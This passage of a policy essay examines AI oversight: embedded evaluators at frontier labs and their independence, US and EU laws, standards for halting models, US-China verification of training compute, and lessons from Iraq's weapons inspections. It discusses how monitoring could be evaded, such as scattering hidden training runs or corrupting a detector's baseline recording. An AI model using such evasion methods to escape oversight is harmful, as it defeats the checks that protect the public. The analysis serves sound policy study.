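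Amodei moved from voluntary steps to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposing a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own more capable successors), and a broader slowing of the frontier. He described Anthropic's own measures as first steps that the company hoped to formalise over time. He still thinks stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable.

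Anthropic has already given METR access, and METR has published reports, but much of the rest is still a plan. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and Accenture, a large consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The arrangements did not give evaluators any power to stop a training run. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, another evaluation group, warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

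OpenAI's version is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements do not fulfil the pledge, because each group gets only the access OpenAI thinks it needs for its assessment. Apollo's team of six has four months. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz says looks a lot like contract work.

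### Who should choose and pay the inspectors?

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political communication scholar Dave Karpf replies that banks admit those supervisors because the government forces them to. He thinks a closer parallel is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001. Andersen depended on Enron for large fees, and Karpf expects evaluators to become similarly dependent on AI companies.

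Karpf argues that pay would undermine evaluators' independence. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who sits beside its employees, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply to join them, and will hesitate to offend a future employer. If evaluators earn as much as the employees, the people most willing to fund their salaries may be investors in the industry. Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which would like the government to impose on its competitors the tests it already runs.

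The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman found similar problems in the evaluators' own rules. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces how staff and charitable money move between the evaluation groups and the AI industry. A sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), examines the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence, whose employment check misses recent jobs at the developer, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also doesn't stop a developer from withholding future access from a group whose last report it disliked.

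A company's power to decide whether to invite an evaluator back is probably harder to deal with than financial conflicts of interest. A rule can bar evaluators from owning shares, but a voluntary system can't require the company to invite them back.

Karpf's charge that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself is only partly fair. The September essay called on governments to require the other frontier developers to admit embedded evaluators, and the November essay asked for a law. Karpf's criticism fits the current system better than the one Amodei proposes. It is still reasonable to worry about a company helping to write its own rules, even if it wants them to be strict.

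METR's record gives some evidence against capture. It took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, apart from free use of the company's models. It can also afford to lose a client, because donors had committed about $71 million in six months, according to its August announcement. In May METR (2026) wrote that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A captured evaluator would hardly have published either criticism. Both concerned the quality of an argument, though, and neither obviously threatened an Anthropic product. Nobody yet knows how METR or Anthropic would respond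 to a finding that threatened a major release.

Accenture is a harder case because it appears to fall short of the open letter's first condition, which would exclude any evaluator that has other significant commercial business with the developer. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help companies adopt Anthropic's models. Anthropic also pays Accenture for the evaluation, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better.

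A law could fix much of this by funding evaluators through a levy on all large developers, having a public body assign them, and barring them from working for a company for a year or two after inspecting it. Anthropic itself proposed part of this in its June 2026 policy framework, which, according to The Decoder, included a system to rate and assign evaluators so that a company could not choose the most lenient one.

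Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" is premature. An accountant checks figures against settled rules, but no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and a law can't create one. A compulsory audit now could become a formality that reassures the public without good reason. Cotra proposes making the evidence itself more transparent, which is the part that Anthropic redacted most heavily. For now, the law should require companies to give access and evaluators to give reasons, and should be cautious about certificates of safety.

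### From promises to legal powers

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name President Trump prefers for AI. They were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, developers should have four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of what their models can do and how they behave
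- an internal team that checks the monitoring
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives all their reports

The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. A signatory that dismissed its auditor would face embarrassment, and perhaps a claim that it had misled customers, but it would not break any enforceable term. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

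The European Union has the strongest powers of this kind. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models on the European market and presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. Because the Act covers models on the market, a model that a company uses only internally may fall outside these powers. METR's report in the spring was about such models.

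California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines critical incidents narrowly, mostly requiring a death, an injury or a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so an intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare portal could go unreported.

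| Instrument | What an authority can demand | Largest fine | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nothing | None | None |
| EU AI Act | Documents, information, and access to the model, including source code | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments; developers must publish their safety frameworks | $1 million per violation | None |

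For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. A $1 million fine is unlikely to change the plans of a company that spends billions on a data centre, but a public finding that it broke the law might.

California can also use the courts. On 16 November it sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, calling the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The threat of such suits gives companies a reason to be careful even where no specific rule applies, but a lawsuit comes too late to prevent the worst harms.

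Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require developers to publish regular risk reports and hire an independent evaluator, which goes beyond what California and New York already require. It would also let the government block risky models. Congress had passed no comparable law by the end of November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects legislation to become more likely when Democrats take control of both houses in January, though the White House may resist.

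One open question is whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. Amodei argued in November that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, and that obeying it should not shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but he considers Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate" for the superintelligence it is trying to build. In his view, then, evaluators who confirm that a company follows its own safety policy have not shown that the policy is good enough.

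### How much proof should a halt require?

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override some state laws, because its wording was "not precise enough".

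The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. The government would have to show only that a system had a listed trait, not that the system was dangerous. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the list would catch systems people already use.

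Anthropic's draft makes it more likely that a dangerous model goes ahead, because the government can order a halt only if the harm would be catastrophic and imminent and a judge agrees. The imminence requirement suits AI least. A halt works best during training, when the harm may still be months away and depend on what other people do with the model. By the time a court could call the danger imminent, a halt might no longer contain it. The government would also need evidence that only the company holds.

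The Sanders bill is more likely to stop harmless and useful work. It could also miss a dangerous system that lacks the listed traits, since legislators have to write the list before anyone has built the systems they fear. But it acts early and leaves less room for argument about forecasts, which matters if the forecasts are as uncertain as the surveys suggest.

A hypothetical example shows how much the standard matters. Suppose developers propose 1,000 models, 20 of them dangerous, and inspectors have a test that flags 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the safe ones. The test flags 18 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, so a flagged model has only about a 16 per cent chance of being dangerous.

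A judge who wanted danger to be more likely than not would let all 116 go ahead, including the 18 dangerous ones. A rule that halted every flagged model would stop those 18, along with 98 that would have harmed nobody. The stricter rule is better if releasing one dangerous model does more than 5.4 times as much harm as one mistaken halt, because 98 ÷ 18 is about 5.4. In general, a halt is worthwhile when

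p > C ÷ (C + L)

where p is the probability that the model is dangerous, C is the cost of halting a safe model and L is the loss from letting a dangerous one go ahead. If the loss is 99 times the cost, a 1 per cent probability is enough.

A permanent halt needs much more evidence than a short one, because the cost C depends heavily on how long the halt lasts. A sensible law would let a regulator order a pause of a few weeks on credible evidence from inspectors, and the pause would end automatically unless a court extended it. Each extension would require stronger evidence. The company would have to produce its records, and the public would compensate it if the regulator had acted without good reason. This approach would reduce the typical error of each bill, though neither offers it as its main remedy.

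### Damage that oversight could do

Inspectors accumulate secrets from several competitors, which makes them a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers systematically probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. A thief who took a frontier model's weights from an inspector would cause the harm that the inspection was meant to prevent. Evaluators can reduce this danger by working on the developer's premises and equipment, as METR's team at Anthropic does, and leaving the weights where they are.

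For small companies, the problem is cost. Anthropic and Accenture expect to spend at least $2 billion over five years, or $400 million a year. A young company could not afford even a fraction of that, and a law requiring it would protect the largest developers from competition. METR's autumn assessment took far less work. Two and a half people spent eleven weeks on it, which is little more than half a year of one person's time, not counting the hours Anthropic's staff spent helping them. The EU and California also protect small firms by using thresholds, which legislators have to revise regularly as algorithms improve.

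The most serious harm could come from the state. A government that can stop an AI project for safety reasons can use the same power to punish a critic, favour a competitor or obtain a weapon. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how easily this could happen.

In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. The company refused to lift its bans on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on the government's systems.

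The early court rulings were split. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures, finding them probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The Pentagon had made a second designation under a different law, and on 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it while considering the case.

The government used its powers as a buyer, which do not depend on any AI safety law, so the case is not evidence that safety inspections cause abuse. It does show what officials may do to a developer that refuses their terms. With a general power to block models, they could have threatened every product the company sold, including those that no government agency used, and described the threat as a safety measure.

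The dispute is therefore the best argument for the court hearing in Anthropic's draft, though the draft's requirement of an imminent catastrophe is too strict. Lin ruled about four weeks after Trump's order, which is quick for a court but slow for a company losing customers, so a judge should review any emergency halt within days. The agency that orders halts should be separate from the military and other departments that buy AI. The law should list the dangers that justify an order, and a developer's refusal to sell to the government should never be among them.

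## Can rival states monitor each other's AI development?

No court can make China or the United States open its data centres to the other's inspectors, whereas an American judge can review an order against Anthropic. Each government sees only what the other agrees to show and what its own satellites and spies can find. Negotiations have barely begun. Beijing announced talks on AI as a formal outcome of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, but Washington had issued no parallel statement when Asia Society published *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

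Any limits the two governments agreed on would need verification, which means that each government checks the other's compliance using methods it can trust.

### From declaration to inspection

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a full draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under its strict limits, states would ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only under supervision. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or equivalent computing power, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this rule would affect very few private individuals.

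Each state would first declare its data centres by handing over, within 120 days, a register of every cluster above the limit, with the location, type and number of chips. It would update the register every 90 days. According to a less optimistic forecast in an appendix to the draft, states would start monitoring sites with more than 10,000 chips on the first day but would need two years to find the smallest clusters.

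Inspectors would then count the chips and compare the total with the manufacturers' sales records. They would track each new chip from the factory, and states would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Existing chips are harder to trace, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

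The third task is to log what the chips do. Operators would declare the computing jobs they run, and inspectors would rerun some of them to see whether the results matched. Cameras and meters would record activity, power, heat and network traffic. Inspectors could also insist on slow cables between chips. These would hinder training, which requires chips to exchange far more data than inference (running a finished model to answer users) does. For a supervised training run, the developer would have to show its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. If no method gave enough assurance about a group of chips, the operator would have to switch them off.

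Both powers would compare these records with their own intelligence. They would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide anything from them. Inspectors might visit sites such as aluminium smelters, which use about as much electricity as a large data centre, to check that nobody was running AI chips there.

If intelligence contradicted the records, a state could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have 24 hours to open the site, and officials could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. If American intelligence had a list of 1,000 suspicious buildings, one of which held a secret project, 20 random visits would have a 2 per cent chance of finding it. If better intelligence cut the list to 40, the chance would rise to 50 per cent.

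The draft also has a serious gap, because the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself. A challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of an executive council, and these two countries would be its first members. A veto would look suspicious but would not prove a violation. The other side would have to choose between accepting the doubt and turning to sanctions or, under a separate clause, force.

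### What a hidden project could do

The limit of 16 chips follows from how long they would take to reach each compute threshold. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50 per cent use and lower-precision arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed. On either set of figures, a small secret group could exceed the supervised level within weeks but would need years to reach the banned one.

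Larger hidden sites would be much faster:

| H100s at the site | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard the site is to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Very hard |
| 100 | 3 days | 9½ months | Hard |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |

Projects with around 1,000 chips would be the most troublesome, because they are too small for satellites to detect reliably but could reach the banned level in a month. A thousand chips is also at most 1 per cent of the H100s that smugglers may have taken into China, so a chip count that was 99 per cent accurate could still miss such a project. Under the draft's normal procedure, an accused state has five days to explain itself and another day to open the site. Inspectors could stop a 29-day run if they received a tip in the first three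 weeks, but a run on 10,000 hidden chips would finish before the explanation was due.

But a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would not produce a frontier model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about four times as much. A thousand hidden chips would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The draft's low threshold therefore leaves a safety margin, because a cheater could break the rule long before catching up with the best declared models.

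Three things could use up that margin. First, the cheat could start with an existing open-weight model and continue training it. The draft bans such training above 10²³ FLOP, but 16 unregistered chips would reach that level in six months.

The cheat could also spread a run over many small sites. Sixty-three sites with 16 chips each would hold 1,008 chips, which would cost about $32 million at 2025 prices. This would be illegal, because the draft would count chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would have to find 63 ordinary-looking rooms. Training over ordinary internet connections would be much slower. To preserve that obstacle, Scher and colleagues want to ban research into training methods that work across scattered sites.

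Better algorithms are the most serious problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years it would be 1/81 of what it is now, so 16 chips could do in about 22 days what now takes them five years. To keep the same control over what people can build, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to five after one year and to less than one after three.

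In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心. A treaty that banned only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold well within the range of existing proposals, would have allowed most of these models.

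OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's own loss curve and wrote that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss reflects better algorithms, which a count of FLOP misses, but it does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A rival government would also have to test the model itself to measure its loss, whereas it can count chips without access to the weights.

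Scher and colleagues would instead ban research that improves the algorithms, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips, so they would interview researchers, track where they work and be based inside some organisations. This is feasible because the leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, but it is far more intrusive than checking a data centre. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, an agreement that covers only chips will lose its value within a few years, and a lasting agreement will have to include monitoring researchers.

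### The conflict between transparency and security

Rivals may fail to agree on limits even when both would benefit from them. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain this in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). A state needs enough access to see that its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. If one side needs more access than the other will allow, they can't reach a deal.

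Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses the talks on banning nuclear tests to illustrate the problem. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the site, and they might also spy while there. The two sides had other disagreements and never settled on a number. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspectors.

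No scientist had calculated either number. Suppose seismographs recorded 20 doubtful tremors a year and one was a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 15 per cent chance of catching it, and seven a 35 per cent chance. If five of the 20 were secret tests, the chance of catching at least one would be 60 per cent with three inspections and 92 per cent with seven. Whether 60 per cent is enough depends on how much a government fears being cheated and how much it fears being spied on.

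An AI agreement would expose targets as well as secrets. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips at declared sites, where they are easier to monitor and, if necessary, disable. A government deciding whether to sign would see the register of those sites as a list of targets for its enemy. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries who want to harm a rival may increasingly target data centres, and the strikes in the Gulf, Tehran and Russia in 2026 make that fear reasonable.

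The draft would give foreign inspectors access to secret code, data and methods. Anthropic would not let even METR publish most of its key evidence, so it would be very unlikely to show the same material to Chinese officials.

An article in Lawfare describes cryptographic techniques that might help. They let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is correct, without revealing the data. This could keep a model's weights and training methods secret during monitoring. The techniques can't hide the data center itself, so the fear of attack would remain.

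Daley argues that better monitoring can make the conflict worse. Two states might agree to declare every training run above a certain size, and AI might then become much better at analysing the records. The inspecting state could detect more cheating, but it could also work out things unrelated to the agreement, such as how soon its rival will finish a new model. The rival would respond by sharing less. That would leave more doubt, which opponents of the agreement in the inspecting state would use to demand more access than before.

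His argument is an analogy from arms control, and nobody has yet tested it on a real AI agreement. It is most convincing for systems that give inspectors raw records. If equipment at the site released only an answer agreed in advance, such as "no training took place", better analysis would let inspectors infer little more, and both sides would have to trust the equipment.

Daley also suggests a more modest bargain than a ban, in which each state keeps developing AI but warns the other before a large training run. This could suit both states if neither expected a small lead to last and both feared being surprised. But a state that expected its lead to become a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to let it impose its will on everyone else permanently, would gain the most from secrecy. No technology for checking an agreement would give such a state a reason to sign one.

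### What the technology can do in 2026

In the best recent demonstration, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) placed a sensor around the power supply of an AI chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training or doing inference. A program learned the pattern of the permitted work and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five different ways. When Kimpson disguised training by alternating it with permitted work, the program caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

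The method doesn't need the operator's cooperation or examples of cheating, which makes it attractive to rivals. But it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 10,000 chips each had a monitor with the same error rate, inspectors would get about 27,000 false alarms a day, so they would have to combine signals from many chips before accusing anyone. The program also depends on an honest first recording. When the operator secretly ran training during that recording, the program could learn to treat training as normal and then miss it without any sign of trouble.

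Anthropic has released a prototype that proves which model produced a given answer. The proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as the answer itself, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Proving every answer would take an impractical amount of computing, but proving a random one in a thousand would add less than 10 per cent. The prototype covers only inference. For training, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that no basic technical tool for verification exists, and that governments have to rely on what developers report. Kimpson's sensor can detect that a chip is training a model, but this doesn't show what the model is or how many FLOP it has used in total.

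Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a more complete system, which nobody has built yet. Devices on the network cables copy the data passing between the chips. They turn each piece into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and send only the hashes to the foreign inspectors, while the operator keeps the data. Later the inspectors pick samples of it at random, and the operator loads them into computers cut off from every outside network. These computers check the samples against the hashes, rerun the computations and release only an answer in the agreed form.

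Random checks can be very powerful. If a hidden run leaves 100,000 records and inspectors check one record in 10,000, the chance that they miss all of them is about 1 in 22,000. Cankaya expects a state to be deterred when

p × C > G

where p is the chance of being caught, C is the cost of being caught and G is the gain from cheating. This works well for ordinary gains. But p can't be greater than 1, so if the gain is larger than the penalty, even perfect detection won't deter a cheat unless it comes early enough to take the gain away.

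A mismatch between a record and its hash doesn't prove bad faith either, because a faulty memory chip can cause one. If inspectors excuse every mismatch, a cheat can pass off violations as faults, but if they treat every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya wants the parties to decide beforehand how to investigate, with the operator disclosing more at each stage until the cause is clear. The design also needs guards, cameras and random inspections of the equipment, so it would reduce but not end the need for foreigners on the site.

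Engineers have begun to build parts of such systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which will tap the network and rerun work on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100s, where a government-funded team attacks the equipment and publishes the results even when a defence fails. Amodo's pilot is far smaller than a site with hundreds of thousands of chips, and the team attacking Lucid's equipment is a milder test than a state that can practise on a copy for years.

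People disagree about how much this immaturity matters. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who disclaims expertise, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably require states to shut down data centres and use inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed shut. Better tools would let the centres run again for permitted work. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that simple methods are already enough, because inspectors who worked beside the staff, questioned them and examined the hardware could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide.

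Both are probably right, because they assume different amounts of access. Governments could verify a halt now if they let each other's inspectors into their most valuable laboratories, or if they switched the machines off. They lack the technology to verify one without exposing their secrets or shutting down their data centres. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, calls for more research and testing to find arrangements that both countries could accept. That work is useful even without a treaty, since it widens the range of agreements governments could sign if they became more worried.

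### Spying without an agreement

Without an agreement, a government that wants to know about a foreign AI project has to rely on public information or spying. Scher and colleagues expect states to start gathering intelligence before any treaty, using satellite images and informants in the black market for chips, so that each has some idea of what the other should declare.

Accurate intelligence can calm a rivalry, but only if it shows that the rival is less of a threat than feared. From 1956, American U-2 aircraft photographed Soviet airfields, and the pictures showed far fewer long-range bombers than officials in Washington had feared. A government that wrongly believes its rival is racing towards superintelligence has a strong reason to race as well, so a spy who corrects the mistake may help both countries. But a government that learned its rival was a few months from success might speed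 up or consider sabotage.

The U-2 flights also show that monitoring a rival without its consent can damage diplomacy. The Soviet Union shot one down on 1 May 1960, and a summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later. The discovery of covert monitoring could do similar damage to the new talks on AI. The damage could be even greater, because software planted in a data centre to observe a training run might also be able to ruin it, and the people who find the software can't be sure whether its owners intended sabotage.

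Spying on AI can also harm people who have no part in the rivalry. The computers that train a model may also hold the messages and medical records of a cloud company's customers. A foreign agency monitoring a few hundred researchers may end up reading their families' mail. Informants take the greatest risk, since they can go to prison for reporting a global danger. The draft treaty would offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that paying informants might look like bribing citizens to betray their country.

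A useful ethical test is whether a state would tolerate the same kind of spying from its rival. Satellite photography passes, because the major powers have long tolerated it. In the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, the United States and the Soviet Union even promised not to interfere with each other's means of observation. Breaking into a developer's computers fails for any government that would treat the same act against its own companies as an attack.

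An objection to equal rules is that they favour secretive states. Anyone can learn a lot about American data centres from building permits and company statements, while a closed country may publish almost nothing. If both sides used only satellites and public records, the open state would know less about its rival than its rival knew about it. That justifies some extra spying by the open state, but only to learn the kinds of facts it already publishes about itself, such as a site's size and purpose.

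Governments may therefore watch foreign AI projects from the outside without consent, if they are looking for large dangers and an independent body, such as a court or legislative committee, supervises the work. They may intrude into a developer's systems only if they have specific evidence of a grave danger and no other way to check it. Even then, they should not copy the model's weights. Copying them would not make the project any safer, and it would give the dangerous model to a second government, from which someone else could steal it.

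## What happened when inspectors entered weapons programmes?

Inspectors have entered several secret weapons programmes in the past half-century, and proposals for inspecting AI borrow heavily from their methods. South Africa invited them in, Iraq had to admit them after its defeat in the Gulf War, and Iran accepted them in exchange for relief from sanctions. The Soviet Union kept inspectors out for almost two decades after promising to give up biological weapons.

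### Iraq's hidden programme

The UN-linked International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected Iraqi nuclear sites throughout the 1980s. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a state without nuclear weapons, so it had to accept safeguards. Under this system, a state declares its nuclear material and inspectors check that none has gone missing. Inspectors did not search for undeclared material. Baute recounts in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that Iraq ran a weapons programme undetected for a decade, mostly in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre.

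The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could demand a special inspection of a suspicious site, but it almost never did, because the demand could provoke a crisis with the host government, according to Kelley (2023) in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who inspected sites in both Iraq and South Africa, adds that the United States knew, but the IAEA did not, that a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim in Iraq was producing refined uranium ore.

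Even declared material was at risk of diversion. Iraq held highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb, as reactor fuel under safeguards. The routine inspection of November 1990 confirmed only that the uranium was there at the time. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraqi officials later admitted that they had planned to divert it after that inspection and have it ready for the final stage of weapon-making by April 1991.

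Iraq lost the Gulf War in February 1991. In April, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Inspectors could go anywhere and question anyone, and Iraq had no say over their nationality.

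Iraq still hid what it could. Its first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and mentioned only what the IAEA already knew. In September 1991 inspectors raided two office buildings before dawn and refused to return the documents they found. Iraqi forces held them in a car park for several days before letting them leave with the papers. The team had also smuggled out two progress reports on the bomb programme, and these guided inspections for years.

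Baute, who led the IAEA's Iraq office, writes that by early 1994 no weapon-usable uranium or plutonium remained in the country. Inspectors had also destroyed Al Atheer, a weapons centre whose purpose Iraq denied until 1995. The Security Council had allowed 45 days for this work. UNSCOM (1998) reported that by March of that year it had destroyed 38,537 chemical munitions (some empty), 690 tonnes of chemical agent and Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons factory.

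These results are good evidence that inspectors can disarm a state that resists them. But the inspectors had the authority of a victorious coalition behind them, and their work took a lot of labour. Kelley estimates that nuclear inspections took about 3,000 person-days in the field from 1991 to 1995, not counting UNSCOM's support staff. Iraq later had to pay for the inspections out of its oil revenue.

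The inspectors made mistakes too. They destroyed some centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, before studying them, and so lost evidence of how far Iraqi engineers had got. The IAEA also contaminated samples while handling them, which led to false accusations against Iraq.

### Why nobody could close the Iraqi file

Iraq's most damaging deception involved weapons it probably no longer had. In 1991 it declared 48 operational missiles and kept back another 85, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008). In March 1992 it admitted keeping some weapons but said it had secretly destroyed them the previous summer. No inspector had watched, so Iraq could not easily prove that it had destroyed them.

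Iraq's biological bombs show how hard it can be to verify that weapons have been destroyed. Iraq said it had destroyed 157 bombs of one type in 1991. By 2003 workers had dug up the remains of 128, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The other 29 might have been hidden weapons or unrecognisable scrap. *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the report of Britain's official inquiry into the war, records that UNSCOM said it could not confirm that Iraq had accounted for everything, partly because of this secret destruction and Iraq's continuing policy of concealment.

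The inspectors also depended on intelligence agencies. Most of the Americans on the first nuclear teams belonged to the US intelligence community, and analysts in Bahrain briefed teams before they entered Iraq and questioned them afterwards. An American U-2 spy plane flew in UN markings, and UNSCOM chose its targets. This help was lawful and valuable. Kelley thinks the IAEA would almost certainly not have found Iraq's enrichment plants without it.

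To defeat Iraqi concealment, inspectors carried Israeli scanners that picked up the radio traffic of Iraqi security units, TIME reported. Those units also protected Saddam Hussein. Scott Ritter, who led the effort, said in an interview reposted by the Global Policy Forum that his team threw away anything about Saddam's personal safety and that the United States took over the eavesdropping in March 1998.

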